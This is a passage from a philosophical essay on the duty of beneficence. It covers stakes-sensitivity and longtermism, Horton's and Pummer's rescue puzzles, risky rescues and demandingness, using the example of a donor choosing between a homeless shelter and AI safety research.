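Wiggins also held that beneficence is "by its true nature restricted". He thought it gives a surgeon no reason to do something so terrible as killing one patient to save five, whereas on Ross's view it does give a reason, though a weightier one forbids the killing. This restriction does not help Ruth, since she can fund AI safety without wronging anyone.

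### The stakes-sensitivity argument

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill first argue that the best options open to us today are those with the best expected effects on the far future. A non-consequentialist can accept this and deny that anyone has to choose those options. To close the gap, they offer an argument with two premises:

1. When a great deal of good is at stake, no serious constraint forbids the best options, and the permitting reasons against them are comparatively minor, you ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
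2. The most important decisions people face today meet those conditions.

It follows that in those decisions you ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

You could accept the first premise, the stakes-sensitivity principle, and still believe that you may always save your own child, or that you must never torture anyone, whatever is at stake. Greaves and MacAskill support the principle by pointing to wartime, when people plausibly lose some of their ordinary freedom to enjoy luxuries, live with their families and avoid risking their lives.

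The clearest cases they give for the second premise are choosing a career and choices like Ruth's, where someone has already set money aside for charity and only has to decide where it goes. Ruth might be sorry to leave the shelter, but she wouldn't lose anything comparable to a leg. They find it slightly less clear that the premise applies to how much a person gives in total.

The principle also needs a measure of how much is "at stake", and it makes more sense to compare the expected results of the options than to count the lives under threat. An AI catastrophe would threaten 8 billion lives, but a donation with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it would save less than a hundredth of a life in expectation. Counting the lives under threat would make even that donation a high-stakes choice. Ruth's options differ by seven lives in expectation, which is a lot for one donor but much less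 than is at stake in a war. If C also protected a future population of 12 trillion, however, it would save about 12,000 lives in expectation.

### Unruh's objection

In "Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best", a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Charlotte Unruh rejects the first premise. In the passages that Chappell quotes, Unruh describes the principle as "constrained utilitarianism". It assumes that beneficence always creates a duty to help unless some permission outweighs it, and Unruh thinks a non-consequentialist can deny this. In Unruh's view, people should help others "often enough", but they have no general duty to choose what is best for others, even when doing so would require little sacrifice.

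If Unruh is right, raising the stakes doesn't take away Ruth's freedom to choose whom to help. Higher stakes could do that only by outweighing a permission that exempted her from a duty to do the most good, and on Unruh's view she has no such duty.

Unruh adds that the strength of our reasons to help depends on our commitments, intentions and relationships "in addition to or instead of" the number of interests at stake. If relationships matter in addition to numbers, enough lives could still outweigh Ruth's ties to the shelter. But if they matter instead of numbers, she might have no more reason to protect a whole city than a single street, which Chappell reasonably finds too extreme.

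Someone could make the weaker claim that helping future people is better but not required. Unruh replies that if sacrifices for present and future people both go beyond duty, it isn't clear what difference the higher stakes make. Saving resources for the future seems to be one of many ways to fulfil an imperfect duty.

We may still owe something to future people. Unruh argues in *On our special relationship with future generations* that they are not like strangers in a faraway galaxy, because we bring them into existence. This may give us special responsibilities to plan for the long term in politics, business and society. A government couldn't escape such a responsibility by pointing out that it funds shelters. But the idea is harder to apply to extinction, because a responsibility to the people we create may not include a responsibility to create them.

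### Chappell's buttons

Chappell tests this kind of freedom by imagining that someone is drowning and your finger is resting on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. You lift your finger without pressing it, explaining that the rescue would have done nothing for music, the cause you support. That is plainly indecent. In a second version, another button supports the arts, and only the button you press first will work. Some people may think you can now choose the arts. But if the lifesaving button would prevent a genocide, choosing the arts is indecent again.

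Unruh could agree about the drowning person without giving up any latitude, because many non-consequentialists treat easy rescue as a separate, strict duty. To test beneficence, we need a case that isn't an emergency. Suppose the button would give a child overseas a vaccine that might save her life years from now. If pressing it requires no sacrifice from you, and nobody else gets less help, it still seems wrong not to press it. Latitude is therefore hard to defend when the alternative is to help nobody, though easier when the alternative is to help somebody else, as Ruth does.

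The genocide case is harder for Unruh, since both buttons do some good. Unruh could say that we lose the freedom to choose whom to help when the stakes are that high, but this would concede much of what Greaves and MacAskill want. The remaining dispute would be about how high the stakes must be and how to measure them.

However, the button in Chappell's case is certain to prevent the genocide. Many people who would condemn you for choosing the arts over stopping a genocide would hesitate to condemn you for choosing option A over option C. The genocide case is good evidence that large, certain differences limit our freedom, but not that eight expected lives limit it in the same way when Ruth would almost certainly save nobody. To support the second claim, Chappell also needs the proportional account and the claim that small chances add up across people.

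### What a good person would choose

Chappell also argues that we shouldn't care so much about the word "duty". A good person deciding where to give tries to work out what is most worth choosing, giving proper weight to everything that matters, including any constraints, rather than looking for the least they are required to do. He thinks the stakes-sensitivity principle is beyond dispute if "ought" refers to what is most worth choosing. He can also answer Unruh's question about what difference the stakes make, because higher stakes can make one option much more worth choosing even though several may fulfil your duty.

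That is a good reason for Ruth to think again about the shelter. But it doesn't show that she is acting wrongly, and Unruh could accept it while still denying that there is a moral duty to make the future go best. Much of the disagreement would then be about which of these questions matters more. Someone deciding whether to blame Ruth, or whether she owes anyone an apology, needs to know whether she has failed in a duty. Chappell may be more helpful to Ruth when she decides what to do with next winter's $6,000.

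A good person also might not be so impartial. Riedener argues in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* that caring as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful, though we should probably do much more for the far future than we do now. This may be a reason for Ruth to give less weight to the 12 trillion, but it isn't a reason to give less weight to the 8 billion, who are her contemporaries.

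### When more good doesn't make a duty

Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, offers a counterexample to the stakes-sensitivity principle. He returns to the technician trapped during the World Cup broadcast. If watching the match is good for people, and enough small goods are worth more than one large one, then with enough viewers it would be better overall to let the technician suffer. Adding more viewers can make the difference as large as you like. No constraint forbids you to leave the match on, and your own interests aren't involved. The principle therefore implies that you ought to leave it on, which conflicts with the common judgment that you must stop it. Mogensen needs only the weaker claim that you may stop it.

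You could reply that rescuing the technician always has the better result, however large the audience is. Mogensen answers with a chain of comparisons. Relieving a large number of people from pain slightly less intense than the technician's would be better than relieving the technician. Relieving a much larger number from slightly milder pain would be better still, and so on until you reach the annoyance of missing the match. If each step is an improvement, the last outcome must be better than the first.

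Mogensen denies that duties can be linked in a similar chain to show that you ought to leave the technician there. Suppose a train is about to kill five people. You ought to divert it so that it kills one person instead. You also ought to let it kill the five rather than push someone in front of it who would survive with a life barely worth living. But suppose you can save the five either by diverting the train into a woman, which would kill her, or by pushing her in front of it, which would leave her with a life barely worth living. You don't have to divert it, because pushing her is better for her and worse for nobody.

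When a commenter raised Mogensen's objection, Chappell said it was puzzling that you could have a duty to do something while hoping that you fail. But a defender of the rescue can hope it succeeds while admitting that total enjoyment would be greater if the technician weren't saved.

The technician case refutes the principle as worded, but Ruth can't rely on it, because Greaves and MacAskill could limit the principle to serious benefits, which would exclude half an hour of football and include survival. Mogensen himself doesn't think this is the main problem for longtermism. He says nobody should take seriously the view that saving one identified person takes priority over any number of tiny chances for others, because we would then have to treat one patient instead of running a vaccination campaign that would save billions.

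Greaves and MacAskill make a similar point about a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. Enlisting would hardly improve any particular person's prospects, but the Briton may still have had a duty to enlist. They concede that this differs from giving up a chance to save many identified people. The vaccination example is also less like option C than it seems, because the campaign is practically certain to save people, so Curran could approve of it and still reject C.

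### People who would not otherwise exist

Mogensen thinks the more serious obstacle is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. Policies that affect the far future also change who will be born, as even a drive to the shop can. If a policy leaves people in the year 2500 worse off than the people who could have lived instead, those people can't complain that it harmed them, because without it they would never have existed.

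In Mogensen's main example, Hiroko is planning to have a child. If she conceives now, an infection will cause the child to be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who will be able to see. Mogensen assumes that blindness makes a life go worse, and invites readers who disagree to substitute another condition. Many people think Hiroko has a duty to wait. Mogensen agrees that waiting would be better, but doubts that she has a duty to do so.

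He supports this by imagining different options for Hiroko. If she had to choose between the blind child and no child, she would be free to have the child. If she had to choose between the sighted child and no child, she would be free to have none. It would be surprising, then, if she had to choose the sighted child over the blind one.

Mogensen admits that this isn't a proof. You may risk your life to save someone instead of keeping a promise to meet a friend for lunch, and you may play video games instead of risking your life, but you may not play video games instead of keeping the promise. This is because saving a life at great risk can excuse you from a duty even though it isn't required. But Mogensen thinks nobody has found a satisfactory explanation of why Hiroko must wait.

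Hiroko's choice affects only one life, but Mogensen argues that higher stakes wouldn't create a duty to wait. If she may decline to wait once, he says, she may decline every time she faces the same choice, and after enough repetitions the total difference will be enormous. But being free to decline on each occasion doesn't always mean being free to decline on all of them. Ruth may decline to help anyone on any given day, though she may not go through life without ever helping anyone. Mogensen's argument works only if Hiroko has no requiring reason to wait at all, because otherwise those reasons could add up over the repetitions.

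Mogensen describes a Non-Requiring View, on which the fact that an act would create someone with a good life can make the act permissible but can never make it a duty. A couple may therefore have a child even if this burdens others, but they don't have to. He adds that we do have requiring reasons not to create people whose lives would be full of suffering.

Even if option C would save 12,000 lives in expectation, on Mogensen's view only the eight living people generate requiring reasons. The other lives could justify Ruth in neglecting some other duty in order to work on AI safety, but they can't oblige her to do it. So to decide what she must do, we again compare eight expected lives with one.

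Greaves and MacAskill think this sort of reply would also undermine governments' clear duty to fight climate change, since almost all of the expected damage will fall on people who haven't been born, and any serious climate policy will affect which people are born. Mogensen's view does give governments a requiring reason to prevent lives full of suffering, but much of the damage will instead make good lives less good. To explain the whole duty, he would need to add something like Unruh's special responsibilities.

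Chappell objects to treating good and bad lives so differently. We can decide, for a miserable child's own sake, not to create that child, even though the child will then never exist. He sees no barrier in principle to creating a happy child for that child's own sake. This is a fair answer to anyone who says we can have no reason of this kind to create a happy child. But Mogensen agrees that we have such a reason, and denies only that it can require anything of us.

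### Ignoring a cause altogether

*Compensated altruism and moral autonomy* defends a position between the two pictures of beneficence. On this account, we constantly face requiring reasons to help distant strangers, but our autonomy can permit us to choose between options that are valuable in different ways. Ruth's gift supports a shelter in her own community, while option C might advance a new field of research. So she may be free to choose the shelter even though C would cost her no more.

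Such a permission may no longer apply once the stakes are high enough. Suppose it has a strength of 20. Ruth may then choose the shelter over option C, because 1 + 20 is greater than 8. But on the most optimistic of the earlier estimates, $6,000 spent on AI safety saves 24 lives in expectation, which is more than 21, so she would have to switch.

To see whether she may ignore AI safety completely, suppose her bank makes a different offer. It will give $6,000 of its own money to AI safety if she ticks a box, and otherwise it will keep the money.

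| View | May she give only to the shelter? | May she refuse to tick the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes-sensitivity principle | no, if eight expected lives are enough to make the stakes high | no, on the same condition |
| Strict reading of Kant | only if another duty favours the shelter | no |
| Latitudinal reading of Kant | yes, unless she has given up on people in general | perhaps, on some occasions |
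| Permission based on autonomy | yes, until the difference in lives is too great | no |
| Limited duty | yes, if she helps often enough | apparently, if she helps often enough |

The table treats each choice separately, but Ruth has made the same choice every winter for years. In *Duty and Deontology*, Herman questions the idea that you are "one and done" with morality each time you choose correctly. On Noggle's account in *Give Till It Hurts?* (2009), beneficence means making the welfare of other people generally, not just certain people, one of your fundamental concerns. He compares this to Jane's project of restoring her house. She can spend a free weekend on something else and still be serious about the project, but if she never works on it despite having plenty of time and money, we will start to doubt that she cares.

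Ruth has never given to AI safety, but the goal she is supposed to have is people's welfare, and she works on that every year. She is like someone restoring a house who spends every weekend on the kitchen and never touches the roof. That person is still restoring the house, but if the roof might fall in and crush the kitchen, it would be hard to understand why they never even looked at it. An AI catastrophe would also kill the people in the shelter, so Ruth can't say that it threatens only people outside the group she has chosen to help.

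She may still have good reasons never to fund AI safety. She might learn that her $6,000 would save only 0.004 lives, as on Jones's baseline, or that the project could backfire. She could then keep giving to the shelter even if beneficence is unlimited. If she still believes that C would save eight people in expectation, she needs latitude to choose the shelter, and several of the views in the table give her enough to do so year after year. It is much harder to see how latitude could cover refusing to tick the box, since the shelter would gain nothing and the people who sleep there would be very slightly less safe.

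## Whether those who choose to help must help effectively

If giving up $6,000 would be a serious loss to Ruth, she could have kept the money without doing anything wrong. Some philosophers who accept such permissions not to help still defend an effectiveness requirement, which says that if you make a sacrifice to help, you must not help much less than you could with the same sacrifice. On this view, if Ruth gives the money away, she can't give it to whomever she likes, even though a mediocre charity would do more good with it than her savings account. Their argument for the requirement starts from rescue cases.

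### The all-or-nothing problem

In 2017 the philosopher Joe Horton described a case in which a collapsing building is about to crush two children. You can do nothing, save one child by letting the building crush your arms, or save both by letting it crush your arms. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, examines the puzzle that Horton drew from this case:

1. You may do nothing, because saving anyone would cost you your arms.
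2. It is wrong to save only one child, because you could save the other at no further cost.
3. If one act is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the permissible one rather than the wrong one.
4. So you ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

Someone might be willing to give up their arms to save one of the children, but dislike the other and refuse to save both. Their remaining options are saving one, which is wrong, and saving neither, which is permissible. So they apparently ought to walk away and let both children die. Horton thought the best moral view surely wouldn't discourage this person from saving the one child.

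A few philosophers accept something close to line 4. Muñoz and Pummer, in *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation*, mention Lazar and Christian Barry among those who think saving neither child is better than saving only one. One possible reason is that it is deeply disrespectful to leave a child to die when you could save them with no further sacrifice. Pummer allows that such disrespect can sometimes make helping less than you could worse than not helping at all. Suppose that by giving up both arms you could save either a child's left arm or both that arm and another child's life. Saving only the arm might then be worse than doing nothing. But in Horton's case, saving only one child is still heroic and saves a life, and it is hard to see how disrespect to the other child could make it better for both to die.

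### What the rescuer is willing to give up

Horton's own solution is to reject line 1 for some people. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you can't point to your arms to justify letting the other die. You therefore ought to save both, and if you won't, you ought to do the next best thing and save one. Someone who isn't willing to lose their arms for either child is still permitted to do nothing.

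Horton's view has the odd result that nobody who makes a sacrifice to help others goes beyond their duty. Anyone who makes the sacrifice was willing to make it, and on this view their willingness made it a duty. Horton accepts this result, but could still say that being willing to give up so much goes beyond duty.

Pummer's other objection seems more serious. Suppose two people each come across the building and walk away. The first was willing to lose her arms to save the children, but also willing to let them die to keep her arms. The second had no inclination to help. On Horton's view, only the first acted wrongly, so people who care less would be required to do less.

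McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, offers a different explanation of why saving only one child is wrong. He thinks you have a duty to save the second child because, once you are saving the first, saving the second requires no further sacrifice. He compares this with Shelly Kagan's case of someone who runs into a burning building and finds a child and a caged bird. She has only one hand free, and she comes out with the bird. She had no duty to run in, but once inside she had already taken the risk, so she should have saved the child.

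It may seem unfair that the only person in the crowd who did any good is the only one who did wrong. McMahan answers that only she could save the child at no further risk. She would have had the same duty to do so if the crowd had thrown her in.

That seems right about the fire. It fits Horton's case less well, because there you have to choose between saving one child and saving two before you lose your arms.

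### Permission to do the next best thing

Pummer keeps lines 1 and 2 and rejects line 3. Line 3 works well in many ordinary cases. For example, if you aren't going to say something nice, you ought to say nothing rather than something nasty. But Pummer describes a case in which it gives a badly wrong answer. You can do nothing, press a button that saves a hundred children, or press another that saves the same hundred and also a different child's foot. Pressing either button will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals, where you will die in agony.

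You may do nothing, since nobody is obliged to give up their life like that. Pressing the first button seems wrong, because you could have saved the foot as well without any further sacrifice. If we accept line 3, you must let the hundred children die unless you are going to save the foot too, which is absurd.

Pummer proposes instead that you have a conditional permission, a permission to do one thing given that you won't do something better that you could do. If you aren't going to save both children from the collapsing building, you may save one or neither. Saving only one is still wrong, just as murdering someone gently is still wrong even though anyone who is going to commit murder ought to do it gently. If there are three children and saving any number of them requires the same sacrifice, you ought to save all three or none. If you won't save all three, you may save two or none, and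 if you won't save two either, you may save one or none.

The test that weighs requiring reasons against permitting reasons gives the same answers. Suppose each child's life gives you a requiring reason of strength 10, and keeping your arms gives you a permitting reason of strength 30. Saving only one child is wrong because the requiring reasons to save both are stronger (20 against 10), and keeping your arms can't justify saving only one, since you lose them either way. Doing nothing is permissible because your permitting reason (30) outweighs the requiring reasons to save both (20). If you can't save both, doing nothing is still permissible, because 30 outweighs 10. Saving one is then permissible too, because no remaining option has stronger requiring reasons.

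Muñoz and Pummer recommend this kind of approach because Pummer's original rule fails in a case of Kamm's that resembles the earlier lunch case. You have promised to have lunch with a friend, but you could break the promise either to save a stranger, losing your legs in the process, or to sit at home. Under the original rule, if you don't go to lunch, you may do only what was permissible anyway or what is next best. Saving the stranger is both, so the rule would require you to give up your legs if you skipped lunch. If we instead compare the reasons for saving the stranger with the reasons for sitting at home, losing your legs still excuses you from the rescue.

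### Denying that it is wrong to save one

Some people will find it incredible that a person who has just lost both arms saving a child acted wrongly. McMahan suggested that saving only one child is wrong, because you ought to save both, but not impermissible, because it is better than doing nothing. Pummer finds it hard to see how an act could be wrong without being impermissible, and thinks conditional permissions capture McMahan's idea.

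If you deny outright that saving only one child is wrong, you have to explain to the second child's parents why you were free to leave their child there. You can't cite the loss of your arms, because you would lose them whether you saved one child or both, and disliking the child is no excuse.

The denial is more plausible when you can't save everyone. Pummer considers a version in which you can give up your arms to save either one child or five others. If you save the one, the five do not die for nothing, because that child would otherwise have died. He still thinks you must save the five if you help at all. Saving the one would be wrong if neither rescue required a sacrifice, and he sees no reason why adding the same sacrifice to each should change that. But he admits that his conclusion is less intuitive here than in the original case, and this version is much closer to choosing a charity.

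| View of Horton's case | May you save neither? | Is it wrong to save only one? | If you won't save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the conclusion | yes | yes | save neither |
| Horton | only if unwilling to lose your arms | yes | save one, if willing to lose your arms |
| Pummer | yes | yes | save one or neither |
| Deny line 2 | yes | no | save one or neither |

### Wrong acts that deserve praise

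Pummer also argues in *The Rules of Rescue* that a wrong act can deserve more praise than blame. If you save only one child, you deserve some blame for not saving both, but the praise you deserve for giving up your arms when you could have walked away may well be greater.

This sounds like a contradiction if you think wrong acts are the ones we blame people for. It is less strange if praise and blame depend on what else the person could have done. You did very well compared with someone who saves neither child, but badly compared with someone who saves both. Your motive matters too. If you left the second child because of their race, losing your arms might not be enough to make your act admirable overall.

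So even if Ruth acts wrongly by giving to the shelter, and her neighbour does nothing wrong by keeping his money, we don't have to think better of him. We can admire her for giving even if we criticise her choice of charity.

### From arms to money

In *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), Pummer argues that being free not to help doesn't make you free to help whomever you like. Suppose one runaway train is heading for a single stranger and another is heading for a hundred. You can stop either train by sacrificing your arm, but the tracks are too far apart for you to stop both. You may keep your arm, but it seems wrong to give it up for the one stranger instead of the hundred. Pummer argues that the same is true of giving money, and suggests a general principle that, all else being equal, it is wrong to do something much worse than another act that would require no greater sacrifice from you.

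Pummer gives an example from charity. In the United States, $40,000 can train a guide dog for one blind person, while in Africa it can pay for operations to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, for 2,000 people. If both gifts would cost you the same, the principle implies that paying for the dog is wrong, even if you were free to keep the $40,000. Pummer estimates that about half of the 300 or more people he asked found the contrary view plausible, that if you may keep your money, you may give it to any charity you choose.

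The sacrifices are rarely exactly equal, though. Pummer counts damage to your projects, relationships and personal concerns as a sacrifice, so if you care deeply about fighting blindness, you are allowed to give $1,000 to that cause even when another charity would do slightly more good.

McMahan sets out an argument that would allow much more. Leona Helmsley, an American billionaire, left most of her fortune to a trust whose first purpose was the care of dogs. McMahan thinks much of that money wasn't morally hers to control. But suppose some of it was, and she had no duty to give it away. Because she cared about dogs, giving that money to people would have been a greater sacrifice for her than giving it to dogs. If she wasn't required to make the smaller sacrifice, it seems she can't have been required to make the greater one.

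This argument excuses too much. Suppose you would lose your arms by saving one child, and your arms and a fingernail by saving both. Saving both is a greater sacrifice, and you didn't have to save anyone, but it still seems wrong to leave the second child for the sake of a fingernail. The extra sacrifice has to be large enough to justify the extra loss of life. If option C saves seven more people than the shelter, each with 40 years to live, it saves 280 more years of life. With a multiplier of 100, Ruth would have to mind leaving the shelter as much as losing 2.8 years of good life to justify staying.

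Ruth also differs from the woman with the bird because she decides whether to give and where to give at the same time. If a duty to help effectively arises only once you have made the sacrifice, Ruth may not have that duty when she writes a cheque. But suppose she first puts the money into a donor-advised fund, an account from which she can recommend gifts to charities but can't take the money back. She has then already made her sacrifice, like the woman once she is inside the burning building. It would be strange if Ruth's choice of charity were wrong when she used the fund but fine when she wrote a cheque, so I doubt that McMahan's explanation can be complete.

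### Sinclair's objection

Everything so far assumes that you need an excuse for doing less good than you could. Unruh objected to the same assumption in the stakes-sensitivity principle, and Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, calls it "half-hearted non-consequentialism". A thoroughgoing non-consequentialist starts instead with the duties we owe to people and the claims they have on us. If nobody has a claim to your help, you need no excuse for helping one person rather than another.

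On such a view, leaving the second child in Horton's case can still be wrong, since that child has a claim to a rescue that requires no further sacrifice from you. But the view gives no reason to object to many gifts that do less good than they could. And when people's claims conflict, as when you can save either one stranger or five others, it may not always require you to save the greater number.

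Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, offer people who think this way the principle that it is wrong to make a sacrifice to satisfy one set of claims to aid when you could make the same sacrifice to satisfy a weightier set. On their account, someone has a claim to aid if they are badly enough off and you can benefit them enough. Someone who accepts this principle needn't believe in a general duty to do the most good.

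Sinclair thinks a claims-based argument of this kind can reach only limited conclusions and depends on disputable duties of rescue. The argument also doesn't cover gifts that satisfy nobody's claims. Suppose Ruth's brother gives $6,000 to an opera house, where nobody has a claim to aid. He isn't satisfying a lesser set of claims, so the principle as worded doesn't imply that he acts wrongly. But it may imply that Ruth does, because she helps people with strong claims when she could help people with stronger ones. Horton and Pummer could cover such gifts by treating them as satisfying an empty set of claims, but a thorough non-consequentialist might then suspect that the old default had returned.

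In his later reply to Pummer's book, Sinclair questions whether potential beneficiaries give donors requiring reasons at all. He thinks leaving a child in a pond is wrong because it shows a failure to recognise the child's basic importance, and that we can usually infer this failure only when someone has engaged with the victim's situation. If George dials a wrong number and Roman, the stranger who answers, collapses during the call, George wrongs Roman by just hanging up, although they are in different states. But a cyclist who rides past a river without noticing that a child is about to fall in doesn't commit the same kind of wrong, even though he could have saved the child had he been looking.

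Sinclair thinks most donors are more like the cyclist, because they know that people are dying of poverty but haven't engaged with any particular person's plight. He agrees that inattention can be wrong, as when a parent doesn't check on a child in the bath, but says that extending this to donors would require a theory of what strangers owe each other.

This is a better defence for someone who gives on impulse than for someone who compares charities. If you have read about two patients and know that the same gift could save one or both of them, you can hardly say you didn't notice the second. Pummer also finds it incredible that it could be wrong to give up your arms to save a few nearby strangers instead of many, but not wrong to give money to save a few distant strangers instead of many. Sinclair can explain that difference when donors haven't engaged with anyone in particular, but the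 explanation gets weaker as donors learn more about the people they could save.

### When the larger rescue is only a chance

In all these cases you know that the larger rescue will work. Suppose instead that you can give up your arms to save one person for certain, or give them up for one of three gambles on saving others who will otherwise die:

- a 90% chance of saving two people, which saves 1.8 in expectation
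- a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 8,000 people all together, which saves 8 in expectation
- the same reduction in risk as option C, one in a billion for each of 8 billion people, which also saves 8 in expectation, though those people are in danger only if the catastrophe happens.

You may still keep your arms. The question is whether, if you give them up, it is wrong to choose the certain rescue.

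Pummer wrote in 2016 that we could replace "good" with "expected good" throughout his argument without weakening it. If we do, and expected lives add up across people, the certain rescue is wrong in all three cases. The margin is smallest for the 90% gamble, which offers less than twice as many expected lives as the certain rescue, while the other two gambles offer eight times as many. Francis's version of partial aggregation, which counts small chances of death, gives the same verdicts.

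In *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer suggests that each person also gives you a permitting reason to save them in particular. This is meant to explain why you may save one person's life instead of a second person's life and a third person's finger. If that reason has a strength of 5, and the requiring reason to save each life has a strength of 10, choosing the certain rescue of one person is wrong only when the chance of saving two others is above 75%. It is therefore wrong when that chance is 90%, because the gamble scores 18 and the certain rescue scores 15. The permitting reason can't explain why you may refuse the gamble on 8,000 people, which scores 80 against 15. But Pummer also says that you may save the one when there is very little chance of saving the larger number, which seems to let you refuse both long shots.

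Someone who ignores chances below Buffon's one in 10,000 must take the gamble on 8,000 people but needn't take option C. If their threshold were one in a hundred, they could refuse both.

Under Curran's approach, a 90% chance of life is relevant to a certain death, so two such claims outweigh the claim of one person facing certain death. A one-in-a-thousand chance is not relevant if the multiplier is 100, since you would have to accept a risk of death that small to save a stranger. At the second step, Curran's approach therefore stops requiring the gamble and favours the certain rescue. With a multiplier above 1,000, the 8,000 claims would become relevant and the approach would require the gamble again. The claims in option C would be relevant only with a multiplier above a billion.

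As with option C, it matters that the 8,000 people live or die together. If their chances were independent, you should take the gamble when you assess claims ex post, but still not when you assess them ex ante.

Caution about risk gives more surprising results. If we square probabilities, as in the earlier example of Buchak's theory, the 90% gamble is worth 1.62 lives, which beats the certain rescue, and the gamble on 8,000 people is worth only 0.008. Option C, the one-in-a-billion gamble, is again worth almost nothing if you are cautious about how many lives you save yourself, but about 14 lives if you are cautious about how things turn out for everyone. With the second kind of caution, you would refuse the one-in-a-thousand gamble but have to accept option C, because the 8,000 people are almost certain to die whatever you do, while humanity will probably survive anyway.

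| View | 90% chance of saving 2 | 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 8,000 | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lives, added across people | required | required | required |
| Francis | required | required | required |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 10,000 | required | required | not required |
| *The Rules of Rescue* | required | apparently not required | not required |
| Curran, with a multiplier of 100 | required | not required | not required |
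| Caution about your own record | required | not required | not required |
| Caution about everyone's survival | required | not required | required |
| Taurek | not required | not required | not required |

Horton and Pummer's claims-based principle is hard to place in the table because it depends on what counts as benefiting someone enough to give them a claim. Giving someone a 90% chance of life surely counts, and a one-in-a-thousand chance might, but a one-in-a-billion chance seems too small. So although this principle is the best suited to answering Sinclair, it gives little basis for requiring anyone to fund option C.

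The two sacrifices may also not be equal. Someone who loses their arms saving a child can take comfort in having saved the child, whereas someone who loses them for a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving people will almost certainly have saved no one. That disappointment is a real loss and could count in favour of the certain rescue. But when the sacrifice is a $6,000 donation, the disappointment would have to be very large to justify saving seven fewer people in expectation.

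Even if the strictest of these views is right, it doesn't follow that Ruth should stop giving to the shelter. If she is required to choose option C when she gives at all, but isn't going to choose it, Pummer's solution still permits her to save one person from the cold. If Curran is right, the same reasoning applies to someone who funds AI safety when the same money could certainly save a life. That donor may be acting wrongly, but if they aren't going to pay for the certain rescue, they are still permitted to fund the research rather than keep the money.

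## How much sacrifice beneficence can demand over a life

However well Ruth gives this winter's $6,000, another $6,000 would save someone else. No single gift would ruin her, but giving every time would. Davis (2023), in *The Strength and Scope of Duty*, retells Travis Timmerman's story of Unlucky Lisa, who must reach her bank every day to stop hackers from stealing $200. On the way she always passes drowning children, and if she stops to save them, she arrives too late. On any one day she obviously ought to stop. But if she always does, she loses $73,000 in the first year, and eventually her house, car and books.

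According to the demandingness objection, a moral theory that requires this much must be mistaken. Philosophers first aimed the objection at utilitarianism. Davis gives the example of Julia, who wept over a candied apple costing about $4 because the money might have bought a family a bed net. But Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, points out that the problem arises for anyone who accepts a duty of easy rescue, once that duty applies often enough.

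Giving extra weight to your own interests does little to limit how much you must sacrifice over a life. If $200 is worth two days of Lisa's life and a child would lose 40 years, the child gains 7,300 times as much from a rescue as Lisa loses. Even if she could count her own interests 100 times as much as the child's, she would still have to make the rescue, and the same holds for a thousand such rescues taken together. Option C, the AI safety donation, raises the same problem if small chances add up across people. Each gift passes the 100-times test, but someone who gives $6,000 a year for 40 years gives up $240,000 and will almost certainly save nobody.

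### Doing your fair share

Liam Murphy thinks that complaints about the size of the demand do little more than defend the status quo. He objects to utilitarianism because it requires people who do their part to also do the part of those who don't. On his view, you need only do what would be your share if everyone did theirs. Someone who has already given more than that may stop, however many people still need help.

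Murphy accepts some harsh results. Suppose two children are drowning, and Jane and John could each easily save one or both. Jane saves one and John walks off. Murphy says Jane needn't save the second child. But *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) objects that people in desperate need shouldn't have to suffer for other people's failings either, and that they have far more to lose than the people who could help them.

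Keith Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, suggests a milder version. He thinks it is unfair to make Jane do John's part, but that how much this unfairness matters depends on what she would have to sacrifice. It hardly matters if she only gets wet again, but it might be decisive if she would lose an arm in the second rescue. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, adds that John wrongs both the child he leaves and Jane, who has to take up his slack. That seems right, but Jane's complaint against John is no reason to let the child drown.

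Each person's fair share of the cost of reducing AI risk could be very small. At option C's hopeful rate, $60 billion would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Split equally among a billion well-off people, that is $60 each, so a donor who has given $6,000 has given a hundred times that share.

Work that few people can do is harder to share out. Suppose a job takes a thousand researchers 12 years. If 4,000 people have the skill, a fair share is three years each, and if 3,000 of them refuse, Murphy lets the rest stop after three years with most of the job undone. If only a thousand people have the skill, each one's share is the full 12 years, so Murphy's limit gives the least protection to the people with the rarest skills. They might still have a complaint about their pay, because Murphy doesn't require anyone to end up worse off than they would be if everyone did their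 part, and in that case the rest of us would presumably pay these researchers well.

### A limit on the total

Cullity argues that ordinary duties to help presuppose a limit on how much beneficence can demand. If you are cold and want a coat that belongs to somebody else, and it would be wrong for you to have it, your interest in the coat can't oblige me to hand it to you. So your interest in something can oblige me to help you get it only if it isn't wrong for you to have it. People want to go on living largely for the sake of friendships, projects and pleasures. If I must save your life so that you can enjoy these things, it can't be wrong for you to pursue them, and then it can't be wrong for me either.

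He concludes that we should consider the total sacrifice involved in helping instead of judging each rescue separately. You may refuse a total sacrifice so large that other people could have a duty to help you avoid it, so Lisa can stop before she loses her house. The argument also applies well to AI safety. Ruth would be protecting people so that they can go on seeing their friends and playing music, and it would be odd if she had to give up all of that herself.

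The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* reports Richard Arneson's reply that even if it is wrong for the people you save to spend money on their own pleasures, those pleasures are still good for them, and better than anything you could buy yourself with the same money. A believer in extreme demands can therefore tell everyone to keep giving without contradiction. Cullity grants that he hasn't proved our ordinary judgments about beneficence correct, but he argues that nobody can start from those judgments and reach the extreme demand.

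A fixed lifetime cap has another problem. If Lisa has reached it, she needn't spend even $1 to save the next child.

### Permissions that grow with past sacrifice

In chapter 6 of *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer avoids this by taking into account what you sacrifice over your lifetime. The more you have already sacrificed, the more good a further sacrifice must do before you are required to make it.

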